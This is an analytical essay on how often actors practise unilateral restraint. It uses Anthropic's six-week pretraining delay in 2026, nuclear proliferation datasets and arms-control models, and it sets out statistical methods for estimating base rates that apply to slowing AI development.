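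People disagree about how often Anthropic has held back while rivals went on. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, published a list of decisions that he thought contradicted the company's stated caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with his own list, which included strict filters against biological misuse, a delay in releasing its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks the company had to make several of them for other reasons. Calvin and Amodei each chose cases to support a conclusion, so neither list establishes how often Anthropic has held back.

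One item on Calvin's list is easy to overlook because it involved no visible event. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, once committed the company to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. The third version dropped that commitment. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

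On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic kept selling its existing models and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

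Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The two judgements are compatible because one concerns Anthropic's market position and the other concerns the danger that the delay is meant to reduce. A rival that releases its next model on time may gain six weeks of sales. But Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while pretraining waits, with help from existing Claude models, and the eventual run should benefit from what they learn. Most of the six-week delay therefore only weakens Anthropic's market position, and just a few days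 of it reduce the danger.

Perhaps more importantly, Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would set the period at 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran their own estimates on the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI could come to improve itself. The table combines the two sets of results.

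| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
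| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

The estimates are uncertain, and because both teams used the same underlying model, their agreement is not independent confirmation. A wait can delay a milestone by more than its own length because it is repeated for each new generation of models. The mathematician Olle Häggström still finds 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares such a wait to easing off the accelerator slightly while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

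One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had given up anything, since it might have just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed to the researchers Anthropic had moved as a separate sacrifice. Internal schedules from before the decision would settle the question, but they are not public.

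*AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's recently listed shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This is weak evidence that investors did not expect the delay to badly damage the company, since the price should have fallen if they had. But they were also reacting to the rest of Amodei's essay, including his proposals for legislation that would bind competitors, and one morning's trading is a noisy measure. Anthropic's shareholders can now sell whenever they lose patience, much as Dye's clients could, although a trust with power over the company's board gives its managers some protection.

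Amodei expects this kind of restraint to spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's new recruits often tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the same practices. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the company that claims the influence. Such influence also works best for practices that cost little to copy.

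OpenAI responded on the day of the announcement with an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for shared safety standards and for limits on how far AI should surpass people. This does not yet count as reciprocation, because OpenAI was proposing a limit rather than observing one. OpenAI had also paused training more than three months earlier, so someone scoring that pause could record Anthropic's delay as the response to it, although Amodei did not present the delay that way.

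Anthropic's delay cannot be judged a success or failure until it ends. In January outsiders will learn whether pretraining has begun. Over the following months they will learn whether OpenAI, Google or a Chinese developer used the delay to move ahead. Anyone who plans to cite the case should decide now what would count as success, before the outcome is known.

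## How a fair sample would be built

The lists discussed so far come from people who already knew how most of their cases had ended. A research team could do better by setting its selection rules first and then drawing cases from records made before the outcome was known. Economists could correct their estimates of average mutual fund returns because somebody had listed the funds each year while they were still on sale. Nobody kept such a list for restraint, but a team could piece together parts of one from archives and start recording new cases now.

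### One actor, one decision, one date

Each entry should be one decision to hold back, made by one named actor on one date, with at least one named rival free to continue. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons on 25 November 1969 qualifies. "American restraint in the Cold War" is too broad, because it covers dozens of decisions that ended differently, and a writer can pick whichever ones suit the argument. Nixon's extension of the ban to toxins in February 1970 would get its own entry, since he was giving up something new. Gorbachev's renewals of his nuclear testing moratorium would not get separate entries, because that would count a single pause several times.

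The rival must also be capable. One workable rule counts a rival as capable if, on the date of the decision, it already had what the other side was forgoing, was working on it, or had the money and skills to begin within five years. The five-year limit is arbitrary, but any limit fixed in advance is better than letting coders decide case by case, because they would be tempted to call a rival incapable whenever it failed to take advantage of the restraint.

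The team should use budgets, forecasts and offers that predate the decision to estimate the value forgone in each case. It should keep the cases with low estimates, because nobody can check its judgement if it discards them at the start. Readers who care only about restraint that required a large sacrifice can exclude them later. The team should also publish the candidates it rejected, with the reason for each, so that critics can add them back and recalculate.

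### Records made before the outcome

Several kinds of records document decisions before anyone knows how they will turn out. Each kind has gaps, so a team would need more than one.

| Record | What to look for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons budgets | Items that shrink by half or disappear | Ideas that never received money |
| Lists of cancelled programmes | The official reason given at the time | Programmes that continued under another name |
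| Parliamentary debates | Motions to stop or delay, including defeated ones | Secret weapons, and states without open debate |
| Company announcements and filings | Products withheld, postponed or withdrawn | Products dropped before any announcement |
| Official lists of rival states | Countries thought able to build a weapon | Countries that analysts underestimated |

Knox and Squassoni (2021) describe a 1963 US Defense Department memo that predicted eight more states would acquire nuclear weapons, for a total of twelve. The memo also gave reasons why states might refrain, including cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, moral pressure and the hope that the weapons would not spread. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. A study that followed all eight states would include successes and failures of restraint in the proportion in which they occurred, because the officials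 who wrote the list could not choose states by outcome. Some of the eight may never have wanted a bomb, so each would still have to pass the eligibility test.

The full set of records would be far too large to study, so the team would have to sample it. It could study every large cancelled programme and a random tenth of the small ones, then give each case a weight equal to 1 divided by its inclusion probability. The estimated success rate is

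total weight of the successes / total weight of all eligible cases

Suppose the records contain 100 large cancelled programmes and 900 small ones. The team examines all 100 large ones and finds 20 eligible decisions, of which 8 ended well. Among 90 randomly chosen small ones it finds 30 eligible decisions, of which 24 ended well. A simple count gives 32 successes in 50 cases, or 64%. But the team examined only one in ten small programmes, so each small case counts as ten, and the weighted rate is 248 out of 320, or 78%.

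Weights correct for cases that the team chose not to study, but not for cases that had no chance of selection, such as decisions recorded only in closed Chinese or Russian archives. The team should therefore state which countries and periods the result covers. Periods matter because the conditions for restraint change quickly. Wan and colleagues counted 17 new arms control agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Unilateral restraint may not follow the same pattern, but a sample drawn mostly from one decade could easily mislead.

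### Coders who do not know the ending

Two separate groups should do the scoring, so that hindsight doesn't influence the estimate of what the actor gave up. The first would read only documents dated up to the decision, and judge whether the case is eligible and how much the actor expected to gain from what it gave up. The second would score what happened after one, five and twenty years, without seeing the first group's estimate of that gain. It would record reciprocation, the rival's gain and harm to the actor separately, and could answer "unknown" for any of them.

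Famous cases are hard to disguise, and most historians would recognise Nixon's decision even with the names removed. The team can ask coders which cases they recognised and compare those scores with the rest. If coders consistently score recognised cases lower than unrecognised ones with similar budgets and forecasts, hindsight is probably affecting the scores.

Coders will disagree, and the team should report how much. Simple agreement can flatter the results. If two coders each call 30 out of 100 candidates eligible, they would agree on 58 by chance alone, because 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, allows for this:

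kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agree on 80 of the 100 candidates, kappa is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52, which means they have achieved only about half of the possible improvement on chance. The team should also recalculate the success rate using each coder's judgements alone. If the rate is 40% for one coder and 70% for the other, that difference matters more to readers than the average.

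Cases from the same rivalry need grouping, because they share leaders, suspicions and sometimes documents. Thirty American and Soviet decisions do not tell us as much as thirty decisions by unrelated pairs of rivals. If each rivalry supplies m cases, and r is the correlation between outcomes within a rivalry, then

effective number of cases = number of cases / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If a sample has 30 cases, five from each of six rivalries, and the outcomes of cases within the same rivalry have a correlation of 0.5, it provides only as much information as 10 independent cases. Adding ten more Cold War initiatives would help much less than adding three initiatives from three rivalries not yet in the sample.

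### When somebody considered restraint and said no

In October 1949 the scientists on the US Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee advised against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. In January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to continue. The case has a clear decision, a capable rival and a detailed record, but lists of restraint leave it out because nobody held back. They also leave out Bülow's 1908 plan to slow German shipbuilding, because Tirpitz rejected it.

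A fair sample would include cases in which leaders considered restraint but decided against it. Without them, no one can say how often leaders who consider restraint go on to try it. These cases also help to interpret the success rate. Suppose leaders seriously considered restraint 200 times and tried it 40 times, and 24 of those attempts ended well. The success rate is 60%, but leaders presumably chose restraint when they expected their rivals to respond well or thought they had little to lose, so it might have done considerably worse in the other 160 cases. The best places to look for rejected proposals are minutes, dissenting memoranda, defeated bills and failed shareholder resolutions. The team would need a minimum standard to exclude passing remarks at meetings, such as a written proposal that reached the person with power to decide.

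Coe and Vaynman (2019) take this approach in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asking why rivals so seldom limit their weapons when both could save money by keeping the same balance at a lower level. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of its output. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for the lack of agreements. Inspections could catch cheats, but Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections also reveal military secrets that a rival could use in a war.

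Their model shows when a state will keep an agreement rather than secretly arm:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save through the agreement, G is what the cheat gains from success compared with punishment, and k is the cost of arming. The discount factor δ, slightly below 1, reduces the value of future gains. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. With λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60, k = 1 and δ close enough to 1 to ignore, the agreement holds only if τ is at least 44%.

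If spies and satellites cannot reliably detect cheating, a state has to admit inspectors. But the more the inspectors see, the more tempted the other side is to attack or to build weapons that exploit what it has learned. No agreement is possible when catching cheating requires more access than the state can safely allow.

The great powers' record between the world wars fits this well. They limited battleships, which took years to build in plain view, but not armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. British officials opposed inspections partly because inspectors would have seen how low some of Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. Coe and Vaynman also compare failed and successful rounds of the same negotiation. Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed between 1980 and 1983, when the United States demanded inspections almost anywhere, and succeeded in 1987, after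 it had accepted much narrower access. A study of restraint could use the same design to hold the rivals and the weapon roughly constant.

Counting the arms races that nobody tried to limit would make successful restraint look much rarer. In Scharre and Lamberth's collection, 25 of the 41 attempts with known results succeeded, or 61%. If those attempts came from 400 occasions on which rivals could have limited a weapon, the successes would make up only 6% of the occasions. The figure of 400 is invented, but the true number is surely much larger than 41. The success rate among attempts is useful to someone who has already decided to try, while someone predicting whether a rival will hold back needs the share of all occasions.

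Coe and Vaynman do not give that share. The three settings they examine (Iraq's weapons programmes, the interwar competition and the Cold War) cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the share of arms races they cover could be very different, because the Cold War accounts for far more spending than dozens of regional rivalries combined. They also chose the settings for variety rather than at random. Finally, they explain why agreements are rare, but a state can start holding back alone without inspectors. Unilateral restraint could therefore be more common than arms control, although the problem of inspection returns once the state wants to know whether its rival has followed.

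### A register of new cases

For future decisions, a team can avoid much of this reconstruction by recording each decision before its outcome is known. Medical researchers do something similar when they register trials in advance. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart and lung trials funded by the American government. They found that 17 of the 30 published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards, when registration had become standard. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but researchers who name their main outcome in advance can no longer switch to whichever outcome looks best.

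Anthropic's delay of its next training run shows what an entry could look like.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor and decision | Anthropic postpones pretraining its next model by at least six weeks |
| Date | Announced 30 November 2026, with the date of the internal decision to be added if it becomes public |
| Rivals free to continue | OpenAI, Google and leading Chinese developers |
| Value forgone | Separate estimates by the company, a competitor and an independent analyst |
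| Counts as reciprocated | A rival postpones a comparable run for at least a month, within six months |
| Counts as exploited | A rival brings forward a run or release beyond its earlier plans and gains ground as a result |
| Scoring dates | 30 November 2027, 2031 and 2046 |

The thresholds are debatable, and others might prefer two months to one. But entries should be permanent, with corrections added beside the original text.

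Outsiders should be able to submit entries, because a register that depended on companies and governments would fill up with decisions that made them look good. A company might also register a delay that it needed anyway for technical reasons. Independent estimates of value would catch some of this, especially if they used schedules written before the decision.

Secret decisions are harder to include, as are cases where an actor considers restraint and rejects it. One option is a sealed entry. The actor writes down the decision and publishes only a digital fingerprint of the document, a short code that nobody can turn back into the text. When the actor releases the document years later, anyone can use the code to check that the wording has not changed. Actors could still refuse to open entries that embarrass them, so the register should report how many remain sealed past their opening date.

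### Counting nuclear weapons programmes

Nuclear weapons programmes come closest to having a complete count of past cases. They usually need large facilities, foreign intelligence services look for them, and political scientists have spent decades compiling lists of them for statistical studies.

Many researchers divide progress towards nuclear weapons into exploring, pursuing and acquiring them. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which adapts one of the main datasets, counts a country as considering nuclear weapons if its leaders examine whether to seek them, or if it expands its capabilities without a dedicated programme. A country is pursuing them if it has an active programme to acquire them or to become able to build them at short notice. It possesses them once it has a device it can deliver, even if it has not tested one. By this standard, Ukraine, Belarus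 and Kazakhstan never possessed the Soviet weapons they inherited.

Sonali Singh and Christopher Way used similar stages in an influential statistical study, where pursuit requires a further step towards a weapon, such as a decision by senior officials or work on weapons technology. In *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, Jo and Gartzke (2006) date a programme from the year a country's highest decision maker authorised it. When a programme is secret, they often have to use the year when suspicious activity, such as building a reactor or a reprocessing plant, noticeably increased.

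Müller and Schmidt (2010), in *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation*, treat exploring, pursuing and possessing nuclear weapons as a single category of activity. They doubt that outsiders can reliably distinguish exploring from pursuing, since a state can design weapons on a computer or in a small laboratory. In the chapter's Russian edition, *Малоизвестная история ядерного разворота* (2023), they count 37 states that engaged in such activity between 1945 and 2005, of which 26 (70%) had ended it. That is the most encouraging figure in this literature, but the 26 include South Africa, which built bombs before giving them up, and the three states that inherited Soviet weapons.

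*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) lists 31 programmes in 27 countries, with a state that stopped and started again appearing twice.

The table shows the share of cases in each dataset that ended without a bomb. To make the figures more comparable, it leaves out the three states that inherited weapons and counts South Africa as having acquired them.

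| Dataset and threshold | Cases | Ended without a bomb | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleek, programmes launched | 17 | At most 7 | 41% |
| Jo and Gartzke, authorised or visible programmes | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| Singh and Way, exploration or more, with outcomes known since | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| Monteiro and Debs, exploration or pursuit | 31 | 19 | 61% |
| Müller and Schmidt, any weapons activity | 34 | 22 | 65% |
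| Bleek, exploration or more | 31 | At most 21 | 68% |

Bleek's figures are upper limits because some of the countries without a bomb may still be seeking one.

The share of efforts that were abandoned rises from about two-fifths to two-thirds mainly because the definition of an effort loosens. Every country that built a bomb had an obvious programme and appears in almost any list. The doubtful cases are countries that held discussions, trained physicists or did a few years of research, and nearly all of them stopped. Adding them therefore raises the number of abandoned efforts but not the number of countries that built a bomb. A high abandonment rate can simply mean that the researcher counted many countries with only a passing interest.

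Leaving such countries out can also distort the results. Müller and Schmidt found 11 states to add to Singh and Way's list and 14 to add to Jo and Gartzke's. They argue that the omissions were not random. Several of the missing states, including Italy and West Germany, looked into getting a bomb despite having powerful allies. Others gave up their efforts after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Omitting the first group makes alliances look better at preventing interest in nuclear weapons, and omitting the second makes the treaty look less effective. Müller and Schmidt say this helped lead both studies to overrate alliances and Jo and Gartzke to underrate the treaty.

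Their own list has weak entries too. They include Chile on circumstantial evidence, mainly its dispute with Argentina and its large nuclear research programme, and acknowledge that no good study of the country exists. They include Canada because it took part in the wartime project that built the American bomb. Such cases may belong in a study of why countries lose interest in the bomb, but Canada did not start a rival programme and then renounce it.

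### From 31 programmes to four decisions

None of these percentages measures unilateral restraint. A country can abandon a programme because it has no enemy, because a victorious army makes it stop, or because an ally promises to protect it. Monteiro and Debs coded each country's adversaries and nuclear-armed allies, so their list can be roughly narrowed to exclude some of these cases. They counted a country as an adversary if the state saw it as a direct threat serious enough to warrant nuclear weapons. They identified allies from formal defence treaties and from how the nuclear powers behaved in past crises.

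Of the 31 programmes, 10 produced a bomb, 19 ended without one and 2 have no end date. South Africa is among the 10, but it later dismantled its weapons. Adding it to the 19 gives 20 decisions to give up a programme or its weapons. The table shows which of these remain after each successive test.

| Test | Decisions removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| The state gave up a programme or a bomb | | 20 |
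| It had an active rival at the time | Argentina, Brazil, Romania, South Africa | 16 |
| Nobody imposed disarmament on it by force | Iraq | 15 |
| It had no nuclear-armed ally | Australia (twice), Egypt, Iran under the Shah, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, Taiwan (twice), West Germany | 5 |
| It did not disarm in exchange for concessions | Libya | 4 |

Argentina and Brazil don't belong in the sample, whether or not they were rivals. Jo and Gartzke describe Brazil as expanding its nuclear work in response to Argentina's programme. Monteiro and Debs found no good evidence that either country saw the other as a threat that called for a bomb, and they note that the two worked together to get around restrictions on nuclear technology. Their last direct conflict was in 1828. In November 1990 they jointly renounced nuclear tests and agreed to draft a system of mutual inspections. This was a bargain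 if they were rivals, and if they weren't, neither gave anything up while a rival remained free to continue.

A sample of decisions might still include a case that doesn't show up in the list of programmes. Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, cut the atomic energy agency's budget by 40% in 1984, while Brazil's armed forces were running secret nuclear projects. The cut could count as a unilateral step, and the mutual visits to restricted facilities that began in 1987 as the response. This depends on whether Alfonsín cut the budget to restrain the nuclear programme or because Argentina was short of money.

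South Africa is harder to classify. It had its first weapon by 1979, and in February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered officials to dismantle the arsenal. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola under an agreement signed in 1988, so the threat that had justified the bomb was receding. Researchers disagree about his motives. Ariel Levite, an expert on countries that gave up nuclear programmes, accepts the view that de Klerk wanted to keep the weapons from a government elected by the black majority. Müller and Schmidt think he mainly wanted to restore the country's international standing. On either account he had less need of the weapons than his predecessors, but a coder who thought the Soviet Union was still an active rival in early 1990 could reasonably keep the case in the sample.

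Taiwan had the clearest need for a deterrent of any state on the list. China tested a bomb in 1964, and Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, was worried enough to ask the United States to attack the Chinese programme. Taiwan gave up its own programme in 1977 under American pressure, while it still had a defence treaty with Washington. The treaty expired in 1980, and Taiwan briefly tried again in 1987. Because the United States was both pressing Taiwan to stop and protecting it, coders might remove the case as imposed disarmament or because of the alliance. The order of the tests affects how many cases each one appears to remove, but not how many pass all of them.

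The size of the sample depends on the definition of an ally. Sweden faced the Soviet Union and had no defence treaty, but Monteiro and Debs code the United States as its informal ally. If only formal alliances count as protection, Sweden, Egypt and the second Taiwanese programme return to the sample, and the final number rises from four to seven. Keeping South Africa as well would make it eight.

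The four decisions that pass every test are Switzerland's in 1969, Yugoslavia's in 1961 and 1987, and Algeria's in 1993. Three were made by countries facing the same rival, the Soviet Union, so the four decisions form only two groups of linked cases. None is a strong example of giving up something valuable. Switzerland debated the bomb for two decades without coming close to building one. Algeria had accepted inspections of a reactor in 1992, after American pressure, and it is uncertain whether the reactor was part of a weapons programme. Jo and Gartzke, who require an authorised programme or clear signs of one, list neither country. By their standard, only Yugoslavia's two decisions remain.

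### What remains uncertain

Even the starting numbers are uncertain. A second summary of Bleek, published by another research centre, gives the number of countries that launched programmes as 16 instead of 17. Jo and Gartzke give 1948 as the start of Yugoslavia's programme in one line and 1953 in the next. The dates also vary widely between datasets.

| State | Jo and Gartzke | Monteiro and Debs | Müller and Schmidt |
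|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1946–1969 | 1954–1969 | From 1946–50 to 1966–70 |
| South Africa | 1971–1990 | 1969–1979, when it acquired a bomb | From 1971–75 to 1991–95 |
| Taiwan | 1967–1976 | 1967–1977 and 1987–1988 | From 1966–70 to 1986–90 |
| Argentina | 1976–1990 | 1968–1990 | From 1951–55 to 1991–95 |
| Brazil | 1978–1990 | 1953–1990 | From 1956–60 to 1996–2000 |

Misdating a decision by a few years can change the verdict on it, because a state's rivals and allies depend on the date. The error can also move the decision to the other side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which affects whether the state looks like it acted alone or joined an agreement. The Swiss and Swedish signatures did not bind the Soviet Union to disarm in the same way, so those decisions were still unilateral with respect to the two countries' main rival, but a coder who excludes all decisions made under treaties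 would remove them.

A government can appear to end its nuclear weapons work before it does, as Sweden did. It officially gave up design research in the mid-1960s, but its defence research institute kept studying how to detonate a nuclear device and how small a nuclear shell could be, with the stated purpose of learning how to defend against such weapons. According to Müller and Schmidt, the institute stopped design work only after Sweden signed the treaty in August 1968. Singh and Way nonetheless code Sweden as having explored nuclear weapons and never pursued them.

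Some governments deliberately avoid a clear decision. Narang (2016), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, describes one approach as hedging, in which a state keeps the option of a bomb open without committing to build one. Müller and Schmidt explain that this suits politicians, who can tell opponents of the bomb that they have not chosen to build it and supporters that they have not ruled it out. Such cases will be hard to classify under a protocol that requires one decision on one date. The political scientist Jacques Hymans concluded from official sources that Argentina had never sought the bomb. Müller and Schmidt are sceptical, partly because he acknowledged that officials had given him only selected documents.

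Other efforts may be missing from every dataset. Müller and Schmidt learned by chance of West German experiments relevant to weapons design, probably from the 1960s, and they know of no documents that record them. If such work left no known records in a country with a free press and several inquisitive allies, researchers have probably missed similar work in other countries.

The Soviet Union attacked neither Switzerland nor Yugoslavia after they gave up their nuclear weapons programmes, so both would score well on avoiding harm from a rival. That does not show that restraint was safe for a country in real danger, because the Soviet Union might never have intended to attack. It did not invade neighbouring Finland during those decades either, and Finland had no such programme to give up.

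## What base rate follows for AI

The base rate of unilateral restraint could mean any of four numbers: how often capable actors hold back, how long their restraint lasts, how often rivals follow, and how often rivals gain ground. These can differ greatly even within one case. The United States gave up biological weapons permanently, but the Soviet Union did not follow and gained a lead.

### How often anyone holds back

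We can't get the first number from lists of restraint, because they leave out the actors that went ahead. The closest thing to a wider count is a study by the political scientist James Morrow, cited in Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. Morrow examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". Restraint could be more common in peacetime, since an army that holds back in war may lose soldiers the same day.

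An AI developer has a chance to delay or withhold each new model. The leading companies release several models a year, and in 2026 they publicly held back only a handful of times, so the base rate of restraint is probably low.

Forecasting mutual restraint requires multiplying how often developers hold back by how often rivals then follow. If developers held back on one occasion in ten, and rivals followed in three out of ten such cases, both sides would hold back on only 3% of occasions.

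### Choosing cases that resemble AI

Five tests pick out the past decisions that most resemble a decision to slow down AI.

The actor must have expected what it gave up to bring a large gain for its main business or its security. Scharre and Lamberth report that the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof each listed the factors that decide whether states accept limits on a weapon. Their lists differ, but both treat the weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. AI would rank high on expected gain. AI Impacts expects AI's value to be easier for a single actor to capture than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering.

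There must also be an active rival, which the definition of unilateral restraint already requires.

To be comparable to AI, a historical case of restraint must involve a technology whose development was still accelerating, so a weapon that had stopped improving is a poor guide. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins its argument for slowing down with the observation that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI.

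The technology must have both civilian and military uses. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and say that a ban on all military AI would be like nineteenth-century states agreeing not to industrialise.

Finally, rivals must be able to carry on unnoticed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. Inspections would help less than they do with missiles, because a state could change its software after the inspectors left.

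### Fourteen decisions, scored

The table applies the tests to public decisions about technology that are at least three years old. "Followed" means the most important rival responded with comparable restraint within three years. "Gained ground" covers any resulting lead, whether or not the rival exploited the restraint. Every case has an active rival, so the second column lists failures on only the other four tests: value, acceleration, both uses and secrecy.

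| Decision | Tests it fails | How long it lasted | Rival followed | Rival gained ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google withholds its chatbot, 2020 | None | Over 2 years | No | Yes |
| Anthropic withholds the first Claude, 2022 | None | About 6 months | No | Yes |
| American pause in nuclear testing, 1958 | Both uses | Almost 3 years | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2, 2019 | Value | 9 months | No | No |
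| Google declines to sell facial recognition, 2018 | Value | At least 2 years | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic promises to pause if it cannot control the risks, 2023 | Value | 29 months | Yes | No |
| British naval cut, 1906 | Both uses, secrecy | 3 years | No | Yes |
| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Value, acceleration | Never reversed | No | Yes |
| American halt to reprocessing, 1977 | Value, secrecy | 4 years | No | Unclear |
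| Russian missile moratorium, 2019 | Value, both uses | 6 years | No | Unclear |
| American supersonic airliner, 1971 | Value, both uses, secrecy | Never reversed | No | No |
| Soviet anti-satellite pledge, 1983 | Value, both uses, secrecy | At least 2 years | Yes | No |
| Soviet pause in nuclear testing, 1985 | Value, both uses, secrecy | 19 months | No | Yes |
| American withdrawal of shorter-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Value, acceleration, both uses | Decades | Yes | Unclear |

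In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei says Anthropic held back the first Claude for roughly six months. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime. OpenAI may not have known that Anthropic was waiting, in which case it could not have responded to its restraint.

The 2023 promise is the pledge that Anthropic later dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* dates it to the policy's first version. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The "yes" in the table is generous, because this is the company's own account of its influence and writing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing. The promise fails the value test because Anthropic never had to carry it out.

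Restraint that required a large sacrifice did not last long. The four decisions that pass the value test lasted between about six months and three years, and at least three of them ended because of what a rival did or seemed to be doing. Britain returned to building at full speed because it thought Germany was ahead of schedule, the United States resumed testing after the Soviet Union did, and Google released a chatbot after ChatGPT came out. The two decisions that nobody reversed both gave up something of little or moderate value.

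The table omits some decisions for other reasons. Ukraine and Libya bargained, Carthage disarmed under threat, and the Moriori decided not to fight, which is different from forgoing a technology. The pauses of 2026 are too recent to score. The table also omits four abandoned nuclear programmes (in Switzerland, Yugoslavia and Algeria) and two American weapons, the radiological weapon and the 60-megaton bomb. All six fail the value test, and no rival matched any of them within three years.

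### From counts to estimates

With so few cases, the raw share of successes can be absurd. If rivals followed in none of two cases, the raw share is 0%, but nobody should conclude that rivals never follow. A simple Bayesian rule avoids this:

estimate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule starts by treating every possible success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then adjusts for the cases observed, which is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If rivals followed in 3 of 12 cases, the raw share is 25%, and the rule gives 4/14, or 29%. By the same calculation, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 9% and 54%, provided the cases are independent and fairly chosen.

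The next table applies the rule to the fourteen decisions, first under strict criteria and then under looser ones, with ranges in brackets. The counts for rivals that gained ground exclude cases marked "unclear".

| Which decisions count | Rival followed | Estimate | Rival gained ground | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that pass all five tests | 0 of 2 | 25% (1–71%) | 2 of 2 | 75% (29–99%) |
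| Those that pass the value test | 1 of 4 | 33% (5–72%) | 4 of 4 | 83% (48–99%) |
| Those that pass at least four tests | 2 of 6 | 38% (10–71%) | 3 of 5 | 57% (22–88%) |
| All fourteen | 4 of 14 | 31% (12–55%) | 6 of 10 | 58% (31–83%) |

These figures are illustrative. They come from a selected sample of decisions documented well enough to score, and a single researcher's judgement could change several entries.

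The strictest class, which looks most relevant to AI, contains almost no information. No rival followed in either of its two cases, so its 25% comes entirely from the rule's starting assumption. Both cases are also doubtful. A chatbot threatened Google's advertising business, so Google may have expected to gain little from releasing one. Although a company can prepare a launch in secret, the launch itself is public, so a stricter coder would say that both cases fail the secrecy test. That would leave no cases, and the rule would give 50% with a range from 2.5% to 97.5%.

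The four decisions that pass the value test are more useful. Rivals gained ground in all four, though not always by much, and sometimes they would have made the same moves anyway. The Soviet Union, the only rival that followed the other side's restraint, later used the pause to get a head start in atmospheric testing. Four cases are too few to say whether rivals gain ground half the time or nearly always.

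Adding the six low-value decisions that the table leaves out would lower the estimate for the broadest class from 31% to 23%. A researcher who searched a little harder for obscure cases could therefore get a noticeably different estimate without making a mistake.

### What the missing cases could do

The estimates also depend on which decisions historians and journalists recorded. If decisions that a rival followed were three times as likely to be recorded as those it did not follow, correcting for this divides the odds by three. An estimate of 31%, or odds of 5 to 11, then becomes odds of 5 to 33, about 13%. The table shows the results under this assumption and under the opposite one, that decisions a rival followed were half as likely to be recorded.

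| Which decisions count | As recorded | If followed decisions were three times as likely to be recorded | If they were half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that pass all five tests | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Those that pass the value test | 33% | 14% | 50% |
| Those that pass at least four tests | 38% | 17% | 55% |
| All fourteen | 31% | 13% | 48% |

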